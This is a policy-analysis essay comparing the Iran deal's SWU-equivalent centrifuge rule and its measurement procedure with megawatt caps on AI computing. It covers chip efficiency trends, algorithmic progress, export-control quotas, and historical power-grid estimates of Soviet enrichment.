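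### Fewer machines as each one improves

Before the agreement, people had suggested replacing old centrifuges with fewer, better ones. The National Interest's *A Solution for the Iranian Uranium-Enrichment Puzzle* proposed phasing out the IR-1s while holding total capacity below an agreed limit. A post on Arms Control Wonk (2014) suggested that each batch of IR-2ms start up only as Iran destroyed IR-1s with the same total SWU. Both proposals would have kept capacity level during the exchange, but the agreement let it rise to about two and a half times the starting level.

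The details are in Iran's long-term plan. The annex required Iran to follow the plan and had the IAEA check its compliance every year, but the parties kept the plan confidential. The Associated Press obtained it in July 2016, and the Institute for Science and International Security then published the plan's sections.

The years in the agreement run from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, so year 11 began on 16 January 2026 and year 13 ends on 15 January 2029. The institute and the Associated Press story, published in The Christian Science Monitor as *Iran deal add-on will relax nuclear restrictions after Year 10, report says* (2016), both put the start of year 11 in 2027, which seems to be a year late. The institute counts 2016 as the first year, which makes 2026 the eleventh. The plan also has the new machines arriving as the ten-year limit on IR-1s ends, which would have been in January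 2026.

From the start of year 11, Iran would take IR-2ms and IR-4s out of storage, build more, and phase out the IR-1s. Capacity would start at 5,060 SWU a year and grow "at a roughly linear rate" until the end of year 13. By then Iran could have between 2,500 and 3,500 of the new machines. The exact number N depended on s, the SWU per year that each machine delivered when the IAEA measured it:

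N = 3,500 if s is 3.6 or less

N = 12,500 ÷ s if s is between 3.6 and 5

N = 2,500 if s is 5 or more

The plan describes the middle case in words, as inverse proportion. The products at the two ends differ by less than 1% (3,500 × 3.6 is 12,600, and 2,500 × 5 is 12,500).

The rule used a centrifuge's output in a working cascade, which for the IR-4 was 3.8 SWU in 2016. Iran could therefore install 12,500 ÷ 3.8 = 3,289 IR-4s. Using the theoretical output of 4.8 SWU would have lowered the limit to about 2,600.

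Every eight months, the permitted number of machines would rise or fall "on a SWU equivalent basis" if their measured output had changed. Suppose Iran had installed all 3,289 machines and a new measurement then gave 4.2 SWU. The limit would fall to 2,976, and Iran would have to remove 313. Any IR-1s it kept running would also lower the limit in proportion to their output. A thousand IR-1s at 1 SWU each would lower the original limit of 3,289 IR-4s by 263.

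Between 3.6 and 5 SWU, then, Iran gained no capacity by improving its machines. Outside that range the rule stopped working as an equivalence:

| Measured SWU per machine | Machines allowed | Total SWU per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 3,500 | 11,550 |
| 3.6 | 3,500 | 12,600 |
| 3.8 | 3,289 | 12,500 |
| 4.5 | 2,778 | 12,500 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| 6 | 2,500 | 15,000 |

The fixed number of centrifuges worked against Iran if its machines performed poorly, since it could not add more to compensate, but worked in its favor if they performed well. Machines that did 6 SWU each would have brought the total to 15,000 SWU, whereas a true equivalence would have cut the number of machines to 2,083. The institute points out that this gave Iran a reason to spin its rotors fast enough to exceed 5 SWU, and it found nothing in the plan or the published agreement that forbade this. By Glaser's theory, going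 from 3.8 to 6 SWU through speed alone would require spinning a rotor 12% to 26% faster, which the institute thought difficult but achievable.

One more line in the formula would have lowered the limit further for centrifuges above 5 SWU, but there is no record of why the negotiators stopped there. They may have thought 5 was a safe ceiling because it exceeded even the theoretical output of the IR-2m and IR-4. The promise of a readjustment every eight months could also support a stricter reading, in which the number of centrifuges allowed would keep falling as output rose past 5 SWU. But the plan explicitly sets that number at 2,500 for "5 or greater", and Iran would surely have quoted those words.

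### How the IAEA would measure a machine

A rule like this requires both sides to agree on a number for each centrifuge model, and outsiders had argued for years over the number for even the simplest model, the IR-1. In December 2009, Arms Control Wonk (2009) described a dispute over it between two groups of American analysts. It concluded that estimates were sensitive to many assumptions and that public data could not settle the matter.

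The annex therefore required the parties to agree on a way to measure the machines before the deal took effect. They did so on 14 January 2016, two days before the deadline. *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution to the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4* (2016), from the European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS, gives the text. Iran's Foreign Ministry put it on its website that December, according to the state news agency IRNA (2016).

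The parties assessed the IR-1 at 1.0 SWU "based on historic experience" rather than measuring it. This was the top of the range that Washington had argued for in the talks. Since IR-1s in cascades achieved between 0.5 and 1.0 SWU, the assessment gave Iran a further reason to retire them. An IR-1 that did 0.8 SWU would still count as 1.0 SWU against Iran's allowance.

For the IR-2m and IR-4, the measurement went as follows:

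1. Iran tells the IAEA the cascade's nominal settings, which are the rotor speed, the temperature, the flows of feed, product and tails, and the way the machines are piped together.
2. The IAEA picks a cascade at random and checks that every machine in it is running at those settings.
3. Iran feeds in natural uranium at a constant rate for nine hours, then collects everything that comes out over the next three.
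4. Both sides weigh the product and the tails. Iran analyzes half of each sample, and the IAEA analyzes the other half in its own laboratory.
5. They do this at the nominal feed rate, at 15% above it and at 15% below it, and then repeat the whole set on the same cascade.
6. The official figure is the average of the two results at the nominal feed rate.

The figure is the result of the separative work formula divided by the measuring time and the number of machines. Six 12-hour runs total three days. If the results looked abnormal, the IAEA could ask for a repeat. If the two laboratories could not resolve a disagreement, it would go to the Joint Commission.

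A cascade of 164 IR-4s, at 3.8 SWU a year each, does only about 0.21 SWU in three hours, which yields about 45 grams of product and 340 grams of tails if it is making 3.67% uranium. A result 5% too low would have let Iran install about 170 more machines, enough for an extra cascade, so it made sense to have two laboratories and two sets of measurements.

Several of the steps kept Iran from producing an artificially low figure. The IAEA chose the cascade, so Iran couldn't offer its worst one. Every machine had to be running, so broken machines couldn't lower the average as they had in the calculations from Natanz production data. But nine hours of settling time may be too short. In Glaser's simulations, a cascade of IR-1-type machines took 24 to 48 hours to reach a steady state after a change in its feed. If the IAEA measured a cascade while its enrichment was still climbing, the result would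 be too low. The short settling time would matter little for a cascade already running at its nominal settings, and faster machines may settle at a different rate.

### Letting the operator choose the settings

The first step was the weakest because Iran decided what counted as nominal. Between 3.6 and 5 SWU, a lower result allowed Iran more centrifuges. Iran could therefore have declared a low rotor speed to get a larger allowance, then run the machines faster later.

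Suppose Iran had an IR-4 centrifuge that could do 5 SWU a year. If it were measured at its best settings, Iran would be allowed 2,500 machines, which could do 12,500 SWU a year in total. If Iran declared settings at which each machine did only 3.6 SWU, it would be allowed 3,500. In a breakout, Iran could turn up the speed and get 3,500 × 5 = 17,500 SWU a year, 40% more than the rule was meant to allow. According to Glaser's theory, running the rotor 8% to 15% below its best speed would be enough to produce the low reading.

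The runs at higher and lower feed would not reveal this. They test whether Iran has declared an odd feed rate, and feed has only a weak effect on output. In Glaser's model of an IR-1-type machine, halving the feed reduces separative power by less than 10%. Speed has a far stronger effect, but under the procedure the IAEA only confirms that the rotors are turning at the speed Iran declared.

During the talks, Iran offered to spin more centrifuges more slowly. That offer had the same weakness, and the measurement procedure reintroduced the weakness for years 11 to 13.

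To cheat this way, Iran would have had to run its machines slowly for as long as it wanted the larger allowance, giving up enriched uranium that it said it needed. If it ran them faster between measurements, its declared production would be too high for the capacity on record, and inspectors who compared the two would notice. If it didn't declare the extra production, it would have to hide uranium from inspectors with daily access to the plant. The procedure was therefore a fair guide to what Iran would produce in normal operation. It was a weaker guide to breakout, because a government in a hurry would not keep its machines at their nominal settings. A test at the highest speed the machines could sustain would have been a better guide to breakout, although Iran might have refused to reveal that speed.

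### Breakout time by year 13

By the end of year 13, the plan also allowed Iran to run one full test cascade of up to 150 IR-6s and another of up to 84 IR-8s. The Institute for Science and International Security credited these cascades with 975 and 1,092 SWU a year, which brought the total with the new machines to 14,567 SWU a year. That was about three times the capacity of the 5,060 IR-1s, so the institute divided the original 12-month breakout time by three and estimated four months. In August 2015, after talking to American and European officials, it had estimated six months.

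The five-step calculation used earlier for the 5,060 machines gives much the same answer. Even with the permitted stockpile, producing enough enriched uranium for a bomb still takes about 4,750 SWU, or 3.9 months at 14,567 SWU a year. Re-piping would add a few weeks, so a total of four and a half months or slightly more seems likelier than four. The institute accepted that simple scaling might give too short a time. Its total may also be slightly high, because the plan can be read as including the two test cascades in the planned growth. If Iran had used the gap in the rule and reached 6 SWU per machine, enrichment would have taken 3.3 months.

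When the plan leaked, State Department spokesman Mark Toner denied that breakout time would "go off a cliff" or halve by year 11. That was literally true. If capacity grew linearly, it would reach about 7,500 SWU by the end of year 11, for a breakout time of eight months, and breakout time would not fall to six months until the end of year 12. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz said the administration had promised a one-year breakout time for only ten years. The Arms Control Association had been less careful. Its *Appendix D* said that the limits in years 11 to 13 would keep Iran's overall enrichment capacity the same.

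The plan stopped at the end of year 13. For the last two years of the agreement, Iran would have had no limit on its number of IR-2ms and IR-4s, although the caps on its stockpile and enrichment level would have stayed in place. Iran intended to build up quickly to 100,000 SWU a year. At that capacity, the same 4,750 SWU would take 17 days.

The IAEA never applied the rule, because Iran abandoned the limits years before the rule was due to start. According to Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2022), in *Updated Highlights of Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges for December 2022*, Iran had about 24,500 SWU a year installed by November 2022. That was nearly twice the combined capacity the new machines would have had at the end of year 13. American and Israeli strikes in June 2025, and again from February to April 2026, then destroyed most of the country's nuclear assets (FDD,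 *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress*). When year 11 began, between the two rounds of strikes, there was no agreed program left to measure.

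## How better chips and algorithms would loosen a megawatt limit

The SWU-equivalent rule in Iran's long-term plan would have cut the number of centrifuges as each one improved. A plain megawatt limit has no such correction. An owner who replaces old AI chips with more efficient ones gets more computation from the same power, and a developer who finds a better training method gets a more capable model from the same amount of computation.

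Chip makers have raised speeds partly by building larger chips that draw more power, and a megawatt limit does work well against gains of that kind. NVIDIA's Rubin does nearly 13 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as the company's A100 did in 2020, but it draws almost six times as much power. An owner who switched from the A100 to Rubin would keep the whole gain under a cap on the number of chips, but under a power cap would keep only the part that comes from efficiency, a factor of about 2.2.

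### Performance per watt since 2020

The table below divides each chip's top speed by its maximum power.

| Chip | First shipped | Power | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Per watt, 16-bit | Per watt, 8-bit | Per watt, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 400 W | 312 | 0.8 | – | – |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 W | 990 | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 1,200 W | 2,500 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
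| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 1,400 W | 2,500 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2,300 W | 4,000 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |

The A100 row comes from NVIDIA's data sheet. The H100 data sheet lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, but that figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The speed for ordinary training is half as high. NVIDIA labels its Rubin training figures and Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit speed as dense, meaning without sparsity. The Blackwell speeds are calculated from Rubin's, using a ratio from the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, who put Rubin at 1.6 times Blackwell's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The power figures for both Blackwell versions come from the hardware site Wccftech. Rubin's 2,300 W comes from a press report in Tom's Hardware, which said NVIDIA had raised the figure from 1,800 W to make the chip faster.

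In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only 23% more efficient than the H100 was four years earlier, and slightly less efficient than Blackwell. Complete Blackwell and Rubin systems are almost equally efficient. For a server with eight Blackwell chips, NVIDIA (2026) lists 36 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and a maximum draw of 14.3 kW. The server is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, which works out to 1.26 trillion FLOP/s per watt. A Rubin rack on its 227 kW setting delivers 1.27 trillion.

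Nearly all of the recent gain is in shorter number formats. In 8-bit arithmetic, Rubin is 2.7 times as efficient as the H100, and a developer who also moves from 8-bit to 4-bit training gets 5.4 times as much arithmetic per watt. According to SemiAnalysis, the columns differ because NVIDIA doubled the width of Rubin's arithmetic units only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, expecting most work to move to those formats. The 16-bit column therefore understates what NVIDIA could have achieved if it had wanted 16-bit speed. But shortening the numbers can't go on for long, because only two halvings separate 4 bits from a single bit.

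The usual estimate of the long-term trend in chip energy efficiency is a gain of 40% a year, from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). An older estimate, in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, is that efficiency doubles every three years, or rises 26% a year. The efficiency of the leading AI supercomputers rose about 34% a year up to early 2025. In the table, efficiency rises from the H100 to Rubin by 5% a year at 16 bits, 28% at 8 bits, and 52% when the H100 at 8 bits is compared with Rubin at 4.

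NVIDIA's projection for training falls in the same range. The company expects Rubin to train a very large model in a month with a quarter as many chips as Blackwell would need. Each Rubin draws 1.9 times as much power, so the gain per watt is about 2.1-fold over roughly two years, or 45% a year. Although this is a vendor's projection for a favorable case, 40% a year seems a fair central estimate for the next few years, with a good chance that the rate falls once the gains from shorter number formats run out.

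The efficiency gains in running finished models can be much larger than FLOP/s per watt would suggest. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that, in NVIDIA's measurements, Rubin systems did up to 30 times as much AI agent coding work per megawatt as Blackwell Ultra systems. The table shows FLOP/s per watt rising only 2.1 times at 8 bits and 1.4 times at 4 bits. Agents reread long histories at every step, so their speed depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, and Rubin's memory is more than twice as fast. The 30-fold gain is probably the best case NVIDIA could find, but even a third of it would far exceed the gain in FLOP/s per watt.

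### Replacing every chip under a 1,000 MW limit

Suppose a country accepts a limit of 1,000 MW in late 2026 and fills it with Rubin chips. As before, that means 250,000 chips, with a combined top speed of 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Four years later the owners replace all the chips. If performance per watt has grown 40% a year, it has risen by a factor of 1.4^4 = 3.84, so the same 1,000 MW now supports 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

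At 40% utilization, a year's computation rises from 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP to 2.1 × 10^29. The country would have needed a limit of 3,840 MW to get that much from Rubin chips.

| Yearly gain per watt | Where the rate comes from | Computing after four years | Limit that would keep computing level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | H100 to Rubin, both at 16 bits | 1.2 times | 810 MW |
| 26% | Epoch AI's older trend | 2.5 times | 400 MW |
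| 40% | Epoch AI's 2024 trend | 3.8 times | 260 MW |
| 52% | H100 at 8 bits to Rubin at 4 bits | 5.4 times | 190 MW |

Owners rarely replace all their chips at once. If computing per watt improved 40% a year and owners replaced a quarter of their chips each year with the best on sale, they would have 2.5 times the original computing on the same power after four years, compared with 3.8 times if they replaced every chip in the fourth year. The rest of the gain would come later, as they replaced the older chips.

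Wenger's version of the limit would allow more computing growth because it covers only additional data centers. Refitting an existing one-gigawatt site with newer chips after four years would add as much computing as building 2.8 gigawatts of new data centers with the old chips, but would not count as an addition.

A cap would also give everyone a stronger reason to save power. Hsiao (2026) observes in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* that NVIDIA already sells Rubin on the premise that electricity, not silicon, is the scarce resource. NVIDIA was able to add 500 W to Rubin because big customers cared more about speed per chip than about power use. Under a binding power limit, those customers would probably give up some speed per chip to save power, so efficiency may improve faster than the historical trend suggests.

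### Better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than performance per watt. Researchers usually express it as the fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this computation falls by a factor of three each year.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a lower figure by experiment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model-building recipe and a published collection of text. They trained small models on many combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP each, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains hardly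 interacted, so they multiply to a 44-fold reduction over six years, or 1.88-fold a year.

The largest of those runs used a hundred-thousandth of the computation at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Patel and Han think clean data may matter less for large models, which can tolerate some bad data. That would make 1.88 too high. But they also point out that much research on model design went into making huge training runs possible, and small runs cannot measure that benefit.

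Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of the same difficulty. A new design might cut computation by a tenth in a run of 10^20 FLOP but by three quarters in a run of 10^25 FLOP, so no single yearly rate of improvement would be right for both.

The newest evidence comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss here means log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

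Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability that a model typically assigns to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17% a year.

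The sevenfold figure does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more computation. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the two causes. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years. Then, within a few months, it fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used the computing power that had built up. If so, the steep stretch is partly a one-time catch-up, and a power cap might have held back the share that came from extra computing.

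There are also doubts about the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4o divides text into pieces differently from GPT-4, and the chart may not correct for this. OpenAI also admits that its test sample is small. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indices of what models can do show no matching break. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which pretraining loss does not capture.

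The flat stretch before 2026 may matter as much for a power cap as the steep one after it. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models still improved greatly, mostly through reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. A regulator who watched only pretraining would have missed most of that progress.

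A yearly factor of two or three is a reasonable working range for gains in algorithmic efficiency, but the difference compounds. Over four years, a factor of 1.88 a year produces a 12-fold gain, and a factor of 3 produces an 81-fold gain. If chips also improve by 40% a year, a fixed 1,000 MW would after four years provide between 48 and 311 times as much effective compute as at the start.

### Why a SWU has no close equivalent

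Inspectors could in principle know the exact top speed of every data center and so detect every gain from better chips. They would still miss gains from better algorithms, because a better algorithm gets more capability from each operation on the same chips at the same speed, and counting operations doesn't measure that increase.

Enrichment has no such gap, because physics fixes the separative work a given job takes, and better engineering cannot reduce it. With tails at 0.3%, making a bomb's worth of uranium takes about 5,360 SWU, the same as in 2015. Only the centrifuges have changed since then, and the agreement included a rule covering them.

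If the SWU needed for a bomb had instead fallen threefold a year, as the computation needed for a given AI capability is said to do, 5,360 SWU would have become 66 after four years. Iran's 5,060 permitted IR-1s, at 1 SWU a year each, would have needed 12.7 months to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb from natural uranium at the start and less than five days at the end, with no extra centrifuges for inspectors to find. At Patel and Han's slower rate, they would have needed about a month at the end of the four years.

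A limit on the computation used in each training run has the same weakness. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, and they estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the limit after about 15 months. If it falls by a factor of 1.88 a year, that would take 26 months. The restrictions on research in their draft are meant to prevent this.

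Some people at the AI companies would rather measure the trained model than the power used to train it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's post with the loss data, Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Each company could then promise not to train a model below a certain loss until it reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

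A limit on a model's loss would work more like the 3.67% ceiling on enrichment than like a cap on SWU. It would account for both better algorithms and better chips, at least in pretraining. But Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, cautions that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Loss figures also depend on the test text and on how a company divides it up, so two companies' numbers are hard to compare. Nobody knows what loss makes a model dangerous, whereas the relation between the percentage of uranium-235 and a bomb is known.

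### Four ways to repair a megawatt limit

**A limit that shrinks on a schedule** requires an agreed forecast of chip improvement but no measurement of chips. To offset a 40% yearly gain in chip efficiency, the limit would fall by 29% a year, from 1,000 MW to 260 MW after four years. If chips improved by only 26% a year, the country would end with a third less computing than it started with. If they improved by 52%, it would end with 40% more. Each year, owners would also have to disconnect working sites or leave them short of power, even if they had bought no new chips. Few governments would agree to the limit needed to offset algorithms as well, which would be 21 MW after four years, or 3 MW at the faster rate of algorithmic progress.

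Dividing by measured performance per watt would avoid the forecast. The parties would agree on a total computing speed, and the limit in megawatts would be

permitted power = permitted FLOP/s ÷ measured FLOP/s per watt

The permitted power for the Rubin fleet is 4.4 × 10^21 ÷ 4.4 × 10^12 = 10^9 watts, or 1,000 MW. After the replacement, the fleet does 3.84 times as much computation per watt, so the permitted power falls to 260 MW. This adjustment is close to what the SWU-equivalent rule did for centrifuges, and it needs a similar testing procedure.

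The parties would first have to agree on the number format to test. A procedure that tested only 16-bit arithmetic would have shown no change in computing per watt between the Blackwell server and the Rubin rack, and left the limit where it was, even though 8-bit computing per watt more than doubled. The parties would also have to agree on the power setting. Iran could have declared a slow rotor speed to get more machines. A data-center operator would instead present chips at their highest power setting, where they are least efficient, then run them at lower power afterwards. Operators can already do this with NVIDIA's power-management software. Inspectors would need to test at the most efficient setting rather than the one the operator declares.

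A freeze on chip models would copy the first ten years of the Iran agreement, when Iran could enrich uranium only with IR-1 centrifuges. With the model fixed, a megawatt can power only a nearly fixed number of chips. Inspectors would need a register of permitted models and a way to recognize them, and manufacturers would have to keep making old designs or hold a stock of spares. Iran kept thousands of surplus IR-1s in storage as spares.

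The freeze would have a drawback that Iran's did not. AI chips serve hundreds of millions of people, who would miss out on the cheaper service and electricity savings that newer chips make possible. It would also preserve the gap between two countries whose chips differ. If each could use only the models it had at the start, equal megawatts would give more computing to the one with better chips for as long as the freeze lasted. Allowing both to use the same model would close the gap, but only if the country that makes it agreed to sell.

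The last fix is to limit computing performance instead of power. Anyone who has measured a data center's power and its FLOP/s per watt can already calculate its FLOP/s, so the megawatt figure is useful only as a cross-check. But inspectors would then have to count chips by model, which is harder than reading a meter.

None of these accounts for better algorithms unless someone also lowers the limit as algorithms improve. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could reduce the computation limit to compensate. The agency would need an estimate of how much algorithms had improved. It could repeat Patel and Han's experiment every year with the latest published methods, but companies keep their best methods secret, and Davidson's example suggests that small tests would miss gains that appear only in large runs. In practice, the agency would have to rely on judgment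 and negotiate each cut separately.

### The quotas of the AI Diffusion Framework

The United States has already written a limit measured in computing performance. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on exports of advanced AI chips. The rule placed almost no limit on 18 close allies and kept China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo largely shut out. Most other countries, well over 100 of them, would each get a quota.

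The quota was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for the three years from 2025 to 2027. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second without sparsity, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, using the format that gives the highest result. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and twice as many at 8 bits, so its TPP is about 15,800 in either format. The quota therefore allowed about 50,000 H100s.

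Multiplying by the number of bits removes much of the distortion from shorter formats. A manufacturer that halves the length of the numbers and doubles the speed gets the same TPP. Rubin comes to 140,000 at both 8 and 4 bits, so one Rubin uses up as much quota as nearly nine H100s:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the quota | Power drawn by those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 50,000 | 35 MW |
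| Rubin | 140,000 | 5,600 | 13 MW |

Power here covers only the chips. As chips improve, the number of chips and the megawatts both fall, while the permitted computing stays the same. The formula needs no forecast or yearly test, because an exporter can take the figures from a data sheet. But it doesn't account for faster memory, so it leaves out most of the gain that NVIDIA reports for AI agents.

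Countries could get chips beyond their basic quotas in several ways. A government that signed an agreement with Washington on security and export controls could double its quota. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s' worth of chips per buyer per year did not count toward the quota. Companies that met American security standards could apply for a separate and much larger allowance, equivalent to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. The rule governed exports, so it did not limit chips that a country made for itself.

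The quotas were never tested, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The bureau objected that the rule burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Neither objection was about TPP, which American export controls had used since 2023 and kept using. The unit seems sound, but a limit is easier to define when one country imposes it on its customers than when two rivals accept it for themselves.

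### Would a loosening limit still slow the race?

Wenger could accept everything above and reply that an imperfect limit would still constrain AI companies, which have relied on using more power as well as on more efficient chips. Up to early 2025, the computing performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year, while their power needs doubled each year. If their power could not grow, their performance could increase only through gains per watt.

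Computing that grows 2.5-fold a year increases 39-fold in four years. Under a fixed power limit it would grow 40% a year, or 3.8-fold over the same period. The limit, which inspectors could partly check from outside, would therefore have a large effect. Even after replacing every chip, a developer would have about a tenth of the computing it would otherwise have had.

The cap has a smaller effect once algorithmic progress is counted. If algorithms improve by a factor of 1.88 a year regardless of the cap, effective computing grows 4.7-fold a year without the cap and 2.6-fold with it. An advance that would have taken four years then takes 6.4. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same advance takes 5.6 years. Under these assumptions, a cap that lasted through the period would delay such an advance by roughly one and a half to two and a half years.

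These calculations assume that algorithmic progress would continue at the same pace under a cap, but it might slow down. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) raises the possibility that many new methods emerge only when developers train at a larger scale, so progress would be much slower if scale could not grow. The cap would then be more effective than the figures above suggest.

Algorithmic progress might also speed up as AI systems take over more of the research. Davidson estimates that AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of computing for experiments. If the pace of algorithmic progress doubled again, from a factor of 1.88 a year to 3.5, effective computing under the cap would grow 4.9-fold a year, slightly faster than the uncapped rate with today's algorithms. Developers would still be behind where they would have been without the cap,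 but they would advance no more slowly than they do now.

Wenger's reply is therefore strongest for a short agreement. Over 18 months, the length of Iran's interim freeze, owners who replaced a quarter of their chips each year would add only about 18% to their computing capacity. But if performance per watt improved by 40% a year, it would rise 29-fold in ten years. A halt as long as Scher and colleagues want would need either a limit measured in something other than megawatts or a megawatt limit that was repeatedly lowered.

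## Is electric power a reliable sign of capacity?

Inspectors enforcing a megawatt limit would look for heavy power use to find sites, and measure that use to estimate what each site can do. Governments have tried both with nuclear plants since the 1940s, and the results depended on the type of plant.

### Estimating Soviet production from the power grid

The first large enrichment plants used enormous amounts of electricity. The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered 44 acres under one roof, and by 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit (Kemp, *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, 2014, passage reprinted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, 2025). France's Georges Besse diffusion plant, which opened in 1979, needed the output of three or four reactors at the neighboring Tricastin power station (La Radioactivité,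 *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity*).

American intelligence analysts tried to estimate Soviet nuclear production from electricity use. One group estimated how much power a region generated, subtracted what its ordinary industry would need, and attributed the rest to nuclear plants. Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, instead tried to trace the power lines into each plant. *The Decryption of a Picture*, by his colleague Lowenhaupt, explains how Reeves did it.

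In 1958 a Soviet magazine printed a photograph of the control room for the Urals power grid. A diagram of the network covered the wall, but censors had taped over the names and meters. Reeves recognized one panel as a hydroelectric station, because a Soviet trade journal had shown how its transmission lines were connected, and he worked outward from there. He checked the lines against about a hundred items in Soviet newspapers and journals, reports from returned prisoners of war, and photographs taken from balloons. In April 1959 he concluded that the diffusion plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk drew 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. Photographs of the site taken by a U-2 spy plane three months later showed that his figure was only about 10% too high.

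Lowenhaupt writes that a plant's output is "directly proportional" to the power it consumes, but to calculate that output an analyst must also know how much electricity the plant needs per SWU. At 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, the usual figure for diffusion, 900 MW used all year would produce about 3.2 million SWU. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, estimates the plant's capacity from Russian histories at about 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957 and 1.8 million in 1962. The usual figure would therefore have overstated the capacity by a factor of between 1.8 and 3.5, even though the power estimate was nearly right. Some of the electricity may have gone to other uses at the site, but the Soviet machines were probably also less efficient. The CIA article *Mission to Birch Woods* notes that the Soviets could not copy American nuclear plants and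 had to design their own.

Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* reports that by 1965 American analysts had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into Soviet diffusion plants but were very unsure how efficiently the plants used it. They could not learn the plants' efficiency from aerial photographs or from studying the grid.

### Centrifuges and the loss of the signal

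US intelligence analysts also missed the Soviet move from diffusion to centrifuges. A pilot centrifuge plant had been running at Verkh-Neyvinsk, now called Novouralsk, since 1957, but in a July 1964 estimate the analysts judged significant Soviet production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the diffusion plants were so large. According to Bukharin, a full-scale centrifuge plant was completed at the site by 1964, while Podvig dates its three phases to 1964–66. Soviet officials guarded the secret closely, and they decided not to react when Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the project, went home and patented the centrifuge design.

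Podvig estimates that the new plant could do 0.72 million SWU a year and raised the site's capacity by about 40%. It would have drawn about 4 MW if it used 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, as modern centrifuges do. Early machines were less efficient, but even at seven times that rate the plant would have drawn only 29 MW. Reeves's margin of error at the same site was 150 MW, so his method could not have revealed the new plant.

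The Soviet Union later replaced all its diffusion equipment with centrifuges, many of them stacked in layers inside the old diffusion halls. Bukharin reports in *Understanding Russia’s Uranium Enrichment Complex* (2004) that electricity use fell about tenfold while capacity rose two to three times, so each SWU took 20 to 30 times less electricity. An analyst tracking only electricity use would have concluded that the country was giving up enrichment.

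France made the same change later. The World Nuclear Association puts the capacity of the centrifuge plant that replaced Georges Besse at 7.5 million SWU a year. At 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, the plant would need about 43 MW, a small fraction of one reactor's output.

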